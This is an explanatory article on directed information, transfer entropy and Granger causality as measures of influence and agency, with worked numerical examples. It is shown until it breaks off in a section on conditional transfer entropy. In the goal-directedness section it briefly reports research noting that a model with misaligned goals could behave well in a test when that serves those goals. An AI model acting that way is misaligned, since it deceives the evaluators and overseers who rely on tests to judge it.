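# Directed information and transfer entropy as tools for detecting agency

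## What does it mean to ask who drives whom?

Directed information, transfer entropy and Granger causality are statistical measures of how much the past of one process helps predict another, beyond what can be predicted from the second process's own past. Economists apply such measures to series like money supply and national income, neuroscientists to recordings from different parts of a brain, and ecologists to populations and moving animals. The measures are directional, meaning the value from A to B can differ from the value from B to A, and they can be computed from recordings alone. Some researchers now define agency by information that flows both into and out of a system, which has brought the measures into the study of artificial intelligence.

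A process is a sequence of random values, one for each moment, such as a share price at each day's close, the voltage at an electrode in each millisecond, or the heading of a fish in each frame of a film. "Random" means only that an observer cannot predict the value with certainty and can only assign probabilities to the possible values. The question of who drives whom concerns two such sequences. It can mean more than one thing, and much of the confusion about directed information and transfer entropy comes from switching between these meanings.

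### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a value is before anyone has looked at it. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all possible values and the result comes out in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since a bet on heads usually wins, and a two-headed coin has none. One can read the figure as the average number of yes-or-no answers per toss that it takes to report a long run of tosses in the most economical code.

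Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable saves in describing another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X), the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Suppose a clerk records the tosses of a fair coin and gets one in ten wrong, at random. The written entry Y is heads half the time, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Someone who saw the toss X is unsure only whether the clerk recorded it correctly, and that uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, the same as for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The toss and the entry therefore share about 0.53 bits. An error rate of 10% destroys nearly half of the information because a reader of the record does not know which entries are wrong.

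Calculating from the record to the coin gives the same 0.53 bits, because mutual information is symmetric. Mutual information alone therefore cannot show which of two variables is the copy.

Conditional mutual information is the mutual information between two variables when a third is already known:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

The measured link between two variables depends on what else the observer knows, and learning a third variable can raise or lower it. Suppose a second clerk copies the same tosses, with a separate 10% error rate. The two records agree 82% of the time and share 0.32 bits. For someone who already knows the tosses, the records share no information, because the coin is all they have in common. Now suppose Z is a note of whether the first clerk made an error. Z alone doesn't help in guessing the toss, but Z and the first clerk's record together determine it exactly, so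 for someone who knows Z, the information shared by coin and record rises from 0.53 bits to one bit.

### Prediction as a notion of cause

Taking time order into account breaks the symmetry. If the first clerk writes down each toss one second late, past tosses provide 0.53 bits of information about the next entry, while past entries provide none about the next toss. An observer who had both sequences but didn't know how they arose could use this difference to work out which one follows the other.

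A usable test must also account for the target's own past. Yesterday's temperature in one town predicts today's in the next town, but the second town's own temperature yesterday already provides much of that prediction. On this view, a source drives a target if the source's past improves the prediction of the target beyond what the target's own past allows. The mathematician Norbert Wiener suggested the idea, and the econometrician Clive Granger arrived at his own version after studying a paper of Wiener's, according to the memoir *Clive Granger* (Hendry and Teräsvirta, 2013).

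Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, started from an impossible ideal. Let U be all the information in the universe up to now, and U − Y the same information without the series Y. Then Y causes X if

σ²(X|U) < σ²(X|U − Y)

where σ² is the variance of the error that the best available prediction of X still makes. If the inequality also holds with X and Y exchanged, there is feedback between the two. Nobody possesses U, so Granger put a chosen set of series in its place and, for practical work, kept to linear predictors. He was open about the price: causality became relative to the chosen set, and leaving out a relevant series could produce a spurious result.

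In bits, the same condition for two processes A and B reads

I(past of A; next value of B | past of B) > 0

and the directed information of the information theorist James Massey adds up terms of nearly this kind over the length of a recording. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook page *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021), remarks that something in this neighbourhood is what Granger should have meant, and that the linear version confused the idea with what people could practically calculate in the 1960s.

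The definition has odd consequences, which Granger accepted. If an observer can predict a series perfectly from its own past, the series cannot have any other cause, because a second series has no error to reduce. For example, a quantity that grows by the same amount every day has no causes in this sense, whatever process produces the growth. The result also depends on the spacing of the measurements. If Y acts on X after one day and the statistician has figures only for every second day, the influence can look instantaneous.

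### Watching and intervening

In ordinary speech "drives" promises more than prediction. It suggests that someone who took hold of the source could move the target.

The two clerks show that one record can predict another without affecting it. Suppose the first clerk writes down each coin toss immediately and the second clerk does so one second later. The first record then gives 0.32 bits of information about the next entry in the second, while the second record's own past gives no information about it. If only these two series are available, the first record is a cause of the second by Granger's definition. But reversing an entry in the first record would leave the second unchanged. The coin is a hidden common cause, an unrecorded process that drives both recorded ones and makes them look connected.

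An intervention means setting a variable from outside to see what changes. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the probability that the second clerk writes heads when we observe that the first did is p(heads | heads) = 0.82. If someone forces the first entry to be heads, the probability is p(heads | do(heads)) = 0.5. Granger built a very similar case, with several noisy copies of one unrecorded series, and his remedy was to add the missing series to the set of variables. That works if one knows what is missing. Hendry and Teräsvirta point out that since nobody ever includes every possible variable, adding more can reverse a conclusion in either direction.

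In 1972 Christopher Sims showed that the money supply Granger-causes nominal national product, which seemed to support the monetarist view that money is the main source of business cycles. As Kevin Hoover recounts in Econlib's *Clive W. J. Granger*, the debate that followed among economists made clear that Granger causality is about predictability, not control. Sims's finding did not imply that the Federal Reserve could steer the economy through the money supply.

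The same pair of series can also show both real and spurious influence. *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025) describes a case in which X acts on Y only briefly. The transfer entropy between them pointed to a much longer-lasting effect because the calculation left out a third variable that was driving both over longer times. An analyst who relied on the recording alone would have identified the direction of influence correctly but overestimated its duration.

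Prediction can understate influence as well. In *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) measure both the effect of knowing a source's state and the effect of changing it in a cellular automaton, a row of two-state cells that each update by a fixed rule from their own state and those of their two neighbours. Under the rule they studied, knowing the left-hand neighbour added an average of 0.080 bits to a prediction from the cell's own last 16 states, or 0.193 bits if the observer also knew the right-hand neighbour. Setting the left-hand neighbour from outside gave a corresponding figure of 0.523 bits. The gap arises largely in regions where the cells repeat a regular four-step cycle. There, a cell's own past predicts its future almost completely, so knowing the neighbour's state adds almost nothing. But the cycle exists only because the cells act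 on one another, and changing the neighbour would disturb it.

Lizier and Prokopenko conclude that both quantities are legitimate but measure different things, and they advise establishing the causal links first where possible. Shalizi does not find the predictive measures compelling as accounts of causality, because they seem to ignore confounding and the difference between inference and influence. He adds, however, that Maxim Raginsky's work connecting directed information with causal graphs has made him less confident of this.

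### Influence, loop and goal

Here, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of some outcome. The software industry uses the term more loosely, for almost any language model with tools and a task. A system is goal-directed to the extent that the pursuit of some outcome explains its behaviour well. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this by how well one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it optimises a given measure of success. On the paper's scale, a mouse that moves at random scores 0 bits, one that heads for the cheese four times in five scores about 0.28, and one that always heads for it scores 1.

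Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, dispute that such a number describes the mouse. They ask whether the goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and argue that a score reflects only the fit between a formal model and the system. That seems right, but whether one explanation predicts the behaviour better than another is still a factual question.

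Three claims are easy to run together here, and each is stronger than the one before:

- **A influences B.** A change in A would change B.
- **A and B form a feedback loop.** B also acts back on A, so that A's outputs affect its own later inputs.
- **A pursues a goal through that loop.** A acts on B as it does because of the outcome this brings about.

An example from a post by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* fits all three. Mr Jones's sprinkler makes his grass greener, which is influence. If he also looks at the grass before deciding whether to water it, there is a loop. To say he has a goal is to say that he waters *because* watering makes the grass green, which implies that he would probably stop if someone replaced the lawn with grass that needs no water.

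A system can have a feedback loop without having a goal. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) mention an electrical amplifier that returns part of its output to its input. The returned signal adds to the input and does not correct anything. They contrast this with negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from a goal restrains the output, as in a torpedo that seeks its target. They also deny that a clock has a purpose because, however orderly it is, it has no final state towards which it moves. They then say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which is hard to reconcile with their own example of a snake whose strike is too fast to be corrected on the way.

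A household thermostat corrects an error by negative feedback, so it has a purpose by the 1943 standard. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a different test, under which a system is an agent if it would change how it chooses its actions when their effects changed. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent by this test. The thermostat and its designers together would count as one, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. A winter's log of temperatures and switch positions would be identical under both verdicts, because they disagree about what would happen after a change that the log does not contain.

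Anyone who studies trained models, meaning neural networks that acquire their abilities from data rather than hand-written rules, faces the same difficulty. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for attributing goals to such systems, and that a model with misaligned goals could behave well in a test when this serves those goals. Failures are also hard to interpret. The language model they studied had to reach a goal square in a small maze, and in 17% of runs it picked up a useless key, which could reflect an unwanted second goal or plain confusion. The test that Kenton and colleagues propose requires interventions, which for a network that no longer learns generally means retraining it in an altered environment. A log of the network's internal activity is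 far easier to obtain. A test for goals that used such logs could cover ordinary use as well as staged trials, and would not have to assume that good behaviour reflects good goals.

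## How does directed information separate the two directions of a loop?

When two processes act on each other, their mutual information combines both influences in one number. Hans Marko, a communications engineer in Munich, worked on this problem in the 1960s. According to *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026), he wanted to describe human interaction mathematically, and he treated a dialogue as two sources of information that each partly respond to the other.

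### Marko's theory and the two monkeys

The usual model of communication has a sender who produces information and a receiver who takes it in. In Marko's model both parties produce it. Take a party Y that interacts with a party X. The total information of Y is the uncertainty about Y's next action for an observer who knows everything Y has done so far. The free information of Y is the uncertainty that remains if the observer also knows everything X has done. Marko called the difference the directed transinformation from X to Y:

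T(X→Y) = total information of Y − free information of Y

Suppose an observer who knows only one animal's past has 2 bits of uncertainty about its next action, and also knowing the other animal's past reduces this to 1.5 bits. Then 0.5 bits per step flow from the second animal to the first. A separate calculation gives the flow from the first to the second. The 1.5 bits that remain are "free" only in the sense that the observer can't predict them from either animal's past, so an animal that acted at random would have a lot of free information.

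Mayer (1971), in *Gruppenverhalten von Totenkopfaffen unter besonderer Berücksichtigung der Kommunikationstheorie*, applied the theory to squirrel monkeys and found that an animal's behaviour depended on roughly the last four steps in the sequence. During a change of dominance between two animals, Mayer observed two typical strategies for exercising dominance. Marko (1973), in *The Bidirectional Communication Theory*, also applied the theory to monkeys and sorted their exchanges into two patterns. Tsur and colleagues describe a "dictator" as generating more free information than its partner and sending more transinformation than it receives, and the "hero" pattern as one in which both animals generate about the same amount of free information but one influences the other more strongly than it is influenced.

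The numbers don't fully support the names. A monkey with high free information and a large outgoing flow is hard to predict and useful for predicting its partner. That fits a tyrant, but it might also fit a nervous animal that its partner watches closely. The example is best read as an illustration of what one can calculate from a record of behaviour.

### Massey's sum

James Massey adapted the idea in 1990 to communication channels. A channel is anything that takes an input X at each step and returns an output Y with some probability, such as a noisy telephone line. It has feedback if the sender sees the outputs and can let them affect later inputs. Write Xⁱ for the inputs X₁, …, Xᵢ. Massey's directed information over n steps is

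I(Xⁿ → Yⁿ) = Σᵢ I(Xⁱ; Yᵢ | Yⁱ⁻¹)

with i running from 1 to n. For three steps this gives

I(X₁; Y₁) + I(X₁,X₂; Y₂ | Y₁) + I(X₁,X₂,X₃; Y₃ | Y₁,Y₂)

Each term is the number of bits that the inputs up to now save in describing the present output, for someone who already knows the earlier outputs. Ordinary mutual information has an almost identical expansion:

I(Xⁿ; Yⁿ) = Σᵢ I(Xⁿ; Yᵢ | Yⁱ⁻¹)

Mutual information differs only in using the whole input sequence Xⁿ where Massey uses Xⁱ, so it also counts what later inputs reveal about an earlier output. If the sender repeats back an earlier output, later inputs reveal a lot about that output, but none of that information travelled through the channel.

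Massey called his definition a slight modification of Marko's. In *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy*, Shalizi finds two differences between the formulas. Marko took the limit of a single term as the past grows longer, while Massey added up the terms from the first step onwards. Massey's sum therefore grows with the length of the recording even if the process's statistics stay the same, so most applications divide by the number of steps, n, to get a rate in bits per step. Massey also included the present input Xᵢ, while Marko's definition, like transfer entropy, uses only earlier values.

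Including the present step makes sense for a channel, because the input at each step comes before the output. The choice is less clear for two animals filmed once a second, since either might have moved first within that second.

### Causal conditioning

A notation due to the information theorist Gerhard Kramer makes the difference between the two measures easier to see. The probability of the outputs causally conditioned on the inputs is

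P(yⁿ ‖ xⁿ) = Πᵢ P(yᵢ | yⁱ⁻¹, xⁱ)

The double bar means that each output is predicted only from what has happened by then. The ordinary conditional probability P(yⁿ | xⁿ) uses all the inputs, so it has the benefit of hindsight. Taking the average of −log₂ of each probability gives two entropies, and with them

I(Xⁿ → Yⁿ) = H(Yⁿ) − H(Yⁿ ‖ Xⁿ)

I(Xⁿ; Yⁿ) = H(Yⁿ) − H(Yⁿ | Xⁿ)

Extra knowledge can't raise average uncertainty, so hindsight can only make the second entropy smaller. Directed information is therefore never larger than mutual information.

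Any joint probability of two sequences also splits into two causally conditioned factors:

P(xⁿ, yⁿ) = P(xⁿ ‖ yⁿ⁻¹) · P(yⁿ ‖ xⁿ)

For a channel, the left factor describes how the sender chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs, and the right factor describes how the channel responds. The split requires no assumption about how X and Y influence each other, because it follows from multiplying the conditional probabilities in the order X₁, Y₁, X₂, Y₂ and so on.

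Without feedback, a sender's next input depends only on earlier inputs. *Capacity of a POST Channel with and without Feedback* (2013) credits Massey with this condition and writes it as a Markov chain, Xᵢ – Xⁱ⁻¹ – Yⁱ⁻¹, meaning that once the past inputs are known, the past outputs give no further information about the next input. When this holds, the directed information from inputs to outputs equals their mutual information.

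### The conservation law

James Massey and his son Peter published the exact relation between the two measures in 2005:

I(Xⁿ; Yⁿ) = I(Xⁿ → Yⁿ) + I(Yⁿ⁻¹ → Xⁿ)

The last term is the backward flow, Σᵢ I(Yⁱ⁻¹; Xᵢ | Xⁱ⁻¹), the information past outputs give about each new input. It has a one-step delay because the sender can't respond to an output before it arrives.

The Masseys proved the law by induction. Permuter, Weissman and Goldsmith (2009), in *Finite State Channels With Time-Invariant Deterministic Feedback*, derive it in a few lines from the chain rule for causal conditioning. Mutual information is the average of

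log₂ [ P(xⁿ, yⁿ) / (P(xⁿ) P(yⁿ)) ]

Replace the joint probability by its two causally conditioned factors and the logarithm splits into

log₂ [ P(yⁿ ‖ xⁿ) / P(yⁿ) ] + log₂ [ P(xⁿ ‖ yⁿ⁻¹) / P(xⁿ) ]

The left part averages to the forward directed information, and the right part to the delayed backward directed information. Every term of the backward sum is at least zero, so the sum is zero only if past outputs never help to predict the next input. Directed and mutual information are therefore equal exactly when there is no feedback in this statistical sense.

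The law also limits how far two parties can govern each other. The two flows add up to the mutual information between the parties, which can't exceed the total information of either one. In a steady process, if the flow from X to Y equals 80% of Y's total information, the flow from Y to X can be at most 20% of X's.

The one-step delay prevents double counting. Suppose the two clerks who copy the same coin tosses write at the same moment. Their records still share 0.32 bits per toss, but neither record's past helps to predict the other. Massey's formula, which has no delay, gives 0.32 bits per toss in each direction, so using it both ways counts the same information twice. Tsur and colleagues therefore also split mutual information into two flows from strictly past values and an instantaneous term that has no direction. The clerks' records have only the instantaneous term. Marko's two transinformations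 leave out the present, so they add up to the mutual information only if that term is zero.

### A channel that carries nothing

Permuter and colleagues use an extreme case to show why an engineer can't rely on mutual information once there is feedback. Their binary channel has an error probability of one half, so each output is a fair coin toss whatever the input was, and nobody can send a message through it. They then feed the output back so that each input is the previous output, Xᵢ = Yᵢ₋₁, with the first input fixed at 0.

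Over three steps the outputs have 3 bits of entropy. The inputs are 0, Y₁ and Y₂, so someone who knows them knows the first two outputs and is unsure only of the last, which has 1 bit of entropy. The mutual information is 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

In the forward direction, the earlier outputs and the inputs so far give no help with the next toss, so all three terms of Massey's sum are zero. In the backward direction, Y₁ determines X₂, which is worth 1 bit, and Y₂ determines X₃, which is worth another. A matrix that Tsur and colleagues describe shows where each bit belongs. The entry in row Xᵢ and column Yⱼ is the information the two share for someone who knows all earlier inputs and outputs, I(Xᵢ; Yⱼ | Xⁱ⁻¹, Yʲ⁻¹):

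| | Y₁ | Y₂ | Y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Entries on or above the diagonal add up to the forward flow, and entries below it add up to the backward flow. The result is the same if the first input is an independent coin toss.

Over n steps the mutual information is n − 1 bits. As n grows, this approaches 1 bit per step, the capacity of a perfect binary channel. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) explains that mutual information measures correlation, which feedback increases without sending anything forward. Massey also proved that for a memoryless channel, in which each output depends only on the current input, the directed information is at most the sum of the step-by-step mutual informations I(Xᵢ; Yᵢ), as *Capacity of Finite State Channels with Feedback* (2022) restates it. In the useless channel each of these terms is zero,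 so the directed information is zero too.

### A loop that runs both ways

The useless channel has a wire in each direction, but only one carries influence. For an example with influence in both directions, suppose a sender transmits one binary digit per step over a line that flips each digit with probability 0.1. The sender sees the digit that arrived and transmits it at the next step, flipping it first with probability r. Let h(x) be the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x, and let s = 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r) be the probability that two consecutive arriving digits differ.

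An observer who knows the earlier arrivals has h(s) bits of uncertainty about the next one, and h(0.1) if the observer also knows what the sender transmitted. The forward flow is therefore h(s) − h(0.1) per step. The same reasoning from the other side gives a backward flow of h(s) − h(r). Once the loop has settled down, the figures in bits per step are:

| Sender's flip probability r | Forward | Backward | Mutual information |
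|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Mutual information changes little from row to row while the balance between the directions reverses completely, which is the kind of separation Marko and Massey wanted.

The line is the same in all four rows, and changing a transmitted digit would change the arriving digit in each of them, yet the forward flow falls from 0.53 bits to zero. A sender who faithfully copies earlier arrivals transmits only what an observer of those arrivals could already predict. The bottom row therefore has the same forward flow as the useless channel, even though its line delivers the correct digit nine times in ten. Someone who suspected this could intervene by replacing the sender's choices with coin tosses, which would produce the top row.

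This pattern arises because the forward flow can't exceed what Marko calls the sender's free information, H(Xⁿ ‖ Yⁿ⁻¹). The outputs contain only what the sender originates and what the noise adds. A sender that perfectly copies the receiver's past outputs has no free information to pass on.

### The capacity of a channel with feedback

Engineers care about directed information because it helps determine the capacity of a channel, which is the highest rate, in bits per use, at which a sender can transmit messages with as small a probability of error as desired. For a memoryless channel, Claude Shannon showed that capacity is the largest possible mutual information between one input and one output, and that feedback does not raise it. Capacity is harder to find when the channel has memory. In the Ising channel, for example, each output is either the current input or the previous one, with equal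 probability, so a digit is certain to arrive correctly only if it repeats the one before it.

For a large class of such channels, those that have finitely many internal states and can get from any state to any other, the capacity with feedback is

C = lim (1/n) max I(Xⁿ → Yⁿ)

as n grows, where the maximum runs over all sending strategies P(xⁿ ‖ yⁿ⁻¹). The formula without feedback has mutual information in the same place. But the two measures are equal when there is no feedback, so, as Tsur and colleagues point out, the only real difference lies in the strategies open to the sender.

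Feedback makes that set much larger. Without feedback, a message of three binary digits corresponds to one fixed string. With feedback, the second digit can depend on the first output and the third on the first two outputs, so the sender needs a tree with one entry for the first step, two for the second and four for the third.

Thomas Cover and Sandeep Pombra used directed information without naming it in 1989, for channels with Gaussian noise. A year later, Massey showed that its maximum rate is an upper limit on capacity. Later work showed that suitable codes reach this limit. *The Capacity of Channels with Feedback* generalised Massey's concept to very broad classes of channels. Permuter and colleagues proved that capacity equals the maximum rate for several kinds of finite-state channel in which the feedback is any fixed function of the output, including a delayed or coarsened version.

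The formula is often impractical to evaluate because the number of strategies grows exponentially with n. It becomes manageable in special cases, such as when each output depends only on the current input and the previous output. The capacity is then the maximum of I(X; Y | previous Y), and the best sender needs to look only at the last output.

### What a tip is worth

Directed information also measures how much tips can increase the growth rate of a gambler's wealth. In 1956 John Kelly showed that when a gambler bets on a series of unrelated horse races and receives a tip before each one, the tips raise this growth rate by exactly the mutual information between tip and winner. Permuter, Kim and Weissman (2011), in *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing*, extended this result to races that depend on one another, with directed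 information in place of mutual information.

Their gambler stakes everything on each race and divides it among the horses, knowing the past winners and the tips received so far. The goal is the fastest growth in the logarithm of wealth. The best policy is to stake on each horse a share equal to its probability given what the gambler knows, and with this policy the tips Y add

(1/n) I(Yⁿ → Xⁿ)

to the growth rate, where X is the sequence of winners. The proof is short. With the best policy, uncertainty about the winners reduces growth bit for bit, and the tips lower that uncertainty from H(Xⁿ) to H(Xⁿ ‖ Yⁿ).

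One of their examples has two horses, where the last winner wins again with probability p and each tip is wrong with probability q. The gain from the tips is h(p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q) − h(q). If p is one half, past winners don't help predict the next one, and tips that are wrong one time in ten add 0.53 bits per race. If the last winner wins again nine times in ten, the same tips add only 0.21 bits, because the gambler already knows much of what they contain. Over 100 races, even this smaller gain multiplies the gambler's typical final wealth by about two million, compared with betting optimally without tips.

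The gain would be larger if the tips came early, because tomorrow's tip is evidence about tomorrow's winner, who is probably also today's. If the bettor gets each tip one race ahead, the gain in the example rises from 0.21 to 0.28 bits. If the bettor has the whole list from the start, the gain reaches the full mutual information rate. Directed information therefore measures the gain from the tips for someone who has to bet as events unfold. For ordinary shares, where a bad choice rarely loses the whole stake, directed information is only an upper limit on the gain.

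A tip can carry information about a horse race without affecting the result. Tsur and colleagues give a clearer example of information flow without influence, in which X is a series of fair coin tosses and each Yᵢ equals the next toss, Xᵢ₊₁. Over n tosses, n − 1 bits flow from Y to X and none flow back, even though Y is defined by copying X, because the measure depends on which value appears first.

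The conservation law has a similar practical meaning in data compression. Suppose an engineer wants to store both sequences of a loop as compactly as possible but designs the code as if the forward link did not exist. Permuter and colleagues show that the extra space this code needs equals the forward directed information, to within one bit. Ignoring the backward link adds the backward flow instead, and ignoring both links adds the sum of the two flows, which is the mutual information. For three steps of the useless channel, the best code needs 3 bits, as does a code that ignores the forward link, but a code that ignores the backward link needs 5.

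## How are transfer entropy and Granger causality related to directed information?

Every term of Massey's sum depends on the entire past, back to the first step of the recording. This is rarely practical with real data, because there are far more possible long pasts than any recording contains examples of. In *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000), the physicist Thomas Schreiber proposed transfer entropy, a measure that uses only a fixed number of past steps. Transfer entropy is nearly the same quantity as the directed information rate, and for one important class of data Granger's regressions compute it exactly.

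### Schreiber's definition

Schreiber wanted to improve on a common measure, the mutual information between one series now and the other a step earlier. The delay gives this measure a direction, but the result still includes whatever the two series share through a common history. One of his tests used a row of 100 numbers, each updated by a fixed rule from its own value and its neighbour's on one side. At one strength of coupling, the row settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. Such a pattern generates no new information, so there was none to transfer. The transfer entropy was zero, but the delayed mutual information was 1 bit.

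The definition has two history lengths, k for the target and l for the source:

T(X→Y) = I(Xₜ₋₁, …, Xₜ₋ₗ; Yₜ | Yₜ₋₁, …, Yₜ₋ₖ)

Equivalently, it is the average of

log₂ [ p(yₜ | last k values of y, last l values of x) / p(yₜ | last k values of y) ]

If the source's past makes no difference to the probabilities, the ratio is always 1 and its logarithm is zero. Schreiber considered l = k and l = 1 the natural choices, and thought l = 1 was usually preferable because it is easier to compute.

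Transfer entropy can miss an influence if the source history, of length l, is too short. For example, if X is a series of coin tosses and Y copies it two steps late, the transfer entropy from X to Y with l = 1 is zero. If the target history, of length k, is too short, transfer entropy can also indicate an influence that doesn't exist. Suppose Y repeats its own value from two steps earlier, with a 10% error rate, and X just copies Y one step late. With k = l = 1, the transfer entropy from X to Y is 0.53 bits, because the latest value of X is the one Y is about to repeat. With k = 2, it falls to zero.

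Schreiber also applied transfer entropy to the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with apnoea, sampled twice a second. Delayed mutual information was almost the same in both directions. Transfer entropy was larger from heart rate to breathing over a wide range of resolutions, which fitted the observation that the patient breathed in bursts when the heart rate crossed some threshold. He added that both signals might be responding to a common trigger.

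### The same-instant term

Now let both histories reach back to the start of the recording. Massey's term for step i includes the source's present value, and the chain rule for mutual information separates that value from the source's past:

I(Xⁱ; Yᵢ | Yⁱ⁻¹) = I(Xⁱ⁻¹; Yᵢ | Yⁱ⁻¹) + I(Xᵢ; Yᵢ | Xⁱ⁻¹, Yⁱ⁻¹)

The first part on the right is transfer entropy with full history. The other part is what the two present values tell about each other for someone who already knows both pasts. For stationary processes, whose statistics don't change over time, both parts settle down as i grows (provided the limits exist), which gives

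directed information rate = transfer entropy with full history + same-instant coupling

Amblard and Michel derived this result in *Relating Granger causality to directed information theory for networks of stochastic processes* (2009). According to their 2012 review, *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory*, the econometrician John Geweke had already found the corresponding split of mutual information for Gaussian series in 1982.

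The same-instant term has no direction. As Amblard and Michel point out, it therefore can't show without further assumptions whether X acted on Y within the step, Y acted on X, or both. It is also possible that neither acted on the other, as with the two clerks who copied the same toss at the same moment.

The size of the same-instant term depends on how often the observer samples. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin once a second, and a clerk writes down the result a tenth of a second later with a 10% error rate. An observer who samples ten times a second always sees the toss before the entry, and the transfer entropy from coin to clerk is 0.53 bits per toss. An observer who samples once a second, at the end of each second, sees the toss and its entry in the same row. Transfer entropy is then zero in both directions, and all 0.53 bits are in the same-instant term. The table would look the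 same if the clerk had written first and the machine had copied the entry with the same error rate.

Tsur and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume no same-instant transfer only when sampling is fast enough. When sampling is slow, transfer entropy omits influence that occurs within a single time step, while directed information includes it but counts it in both directions. Neither measure can recover the order of events within a step.

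### Granger's test as two regressions

Granger's linear version needs only ordinary regression. The analyst predicts the target from its own past, then repeats the prediction with the source's past added:

Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + aₖYₜ₋ₖ + eₜ

Yₜ = a′₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + a′ₖYₜ₋ₖ + b₁Xₜ₋₁ + … + bₗXₜ₋ₗ + e′ₜ

Least squares chooses the coefficients in each line separately, so the a's generally differ from the a′'s. The standard measure of Granger causality, due to Geweke, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the error variances:

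F(X→Y) = ln [ var(e) / var(e′) ]

Extra predictors can't make the best fit worse, so F is never negative, and it is zero when the source's past doesn't reduce the error. If the target is a group of series, Geweke's version replaces each variance with the determinant of the errors' covariance matrix. An analyst can use the two prediction equations without believing that either describes how the data arose.

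Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that when all the series are jointly Gaussian,

F(X→Y) = 2 T(X→Y)

with both sides in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). "Jointly Gaussian" means that every weighted sum of the values follows a bell curve. The proof rests on the formula for the entropy of a Gaussian variable with variance σ², which is ½ ln(2πeσ²). For jointly Gaussian series, the uncertainty that remains once the past is known also has this form, with σ² equal to the error variance of the best linear prediction. Transfer entropy is the difference between two such uncertainties:

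T = ½ ln[2πe var(e)] − ½ ln[2πe var(e′)] = ½ ln[var(e) / var(e′)]

For Gaussian data, the constants in the entropies cancel, leaving transfer entropy equal to half of Granger's logarithm. Gaussian data have no nonlinear effects, so transfer entropy's ability to detect them, often the reason people prefer it, gives no advantage here. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) explains that the two linear regressions already capture all of the difference in entropy.

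Outside the Gaussian case, transfer entropy can be positive when the Granger value is zero. Let X take the values −1, 0 and 1 at random with equal probability, and let each Y be the square of the previous X. The previous X determines Y exactly, so the transfer entropy is the whole entropy of Y, 0.92 bits. But X and its square are uncorrelated, so a linear model predicts Y no better with the previous X than without it, and the Granger value is zero. The reverse doesn't occur, since Barnett and colleagues note that a non-zero Granger value implies a non-zero transfer entropy in general. A linear test can therefore miss a dependence that transfer entropy includes, though in practice transfer entropy is harder to estimate and to test for significance.

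### Half a bit

Suppose X is a series of independent Gaussian values with variance 1, and each Y is the previous X plus independent Gaussian noise, also with variance 1:

Yₜ = Xₜ₋₁ + noise

The variance of Y is 1 + 1 = 2. Successive values of Y come from different X's and different noise, so Y's own past is no help and the first regression has an error variance of 2. Adding the previous X to the prediction removes everything but the noise, which leaves an error variance of 1. So

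F(X→Y) = ln(2/1) = 0.69

T(X→Y) = ½ ln 2 = 0.35 nats = 0.5 bits

Halving the variance of the prediction error always corresponds to half a bit of transfer entropy, and a full bit requires halving the standard deviation. Transfer entropy and Granger causality from Y to X are both zero, because each new X is independent of past Y's. The present X and the present Y are also independent, so the same-instant term in directed information is zero, and the directed information rate from X to Y is also half a bit.

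Published values need care because people report the same result on different scales. Amblard and Michel include the factor of one half in their Granger index, which would give 0.35 here. Another version, the relative increase in error from leaving out the source, would give 1.

If the source has a memory, the same link yields a smaller number. Let each X now be 0.9 times the previous one plus a fresh shock, with the shocks scaled so that X still has variance 1. The rule for Y stays the same. Past Y's now contain clues about the next one:

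| What the first regression uses | Error without X | Error with X | Transfer entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y's last value | 1.60 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Y's whole past | 1.44 | 1 | 0.26 |

Using only one past value would overstate the transfer entropy by nearly 30%. Even that overestimate is well below half a bit, although a change in X would move the next Y by exactly as much as before. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava, 2026) quantifies the loss for two-variable linear systems with one-step histories. The relative increase in error shrinks by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between source and target. That fraction is about 40% here, so the relative increase falls from 1 to 0.60.

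### Removing an indirect link

With three or more recorded series, the analyst can ask what a source adds for someone who already knows the others. Conditional transfer entropy is

T(X→Y | Z) = I(past of X; Yₜ | past of Y, past of Z)

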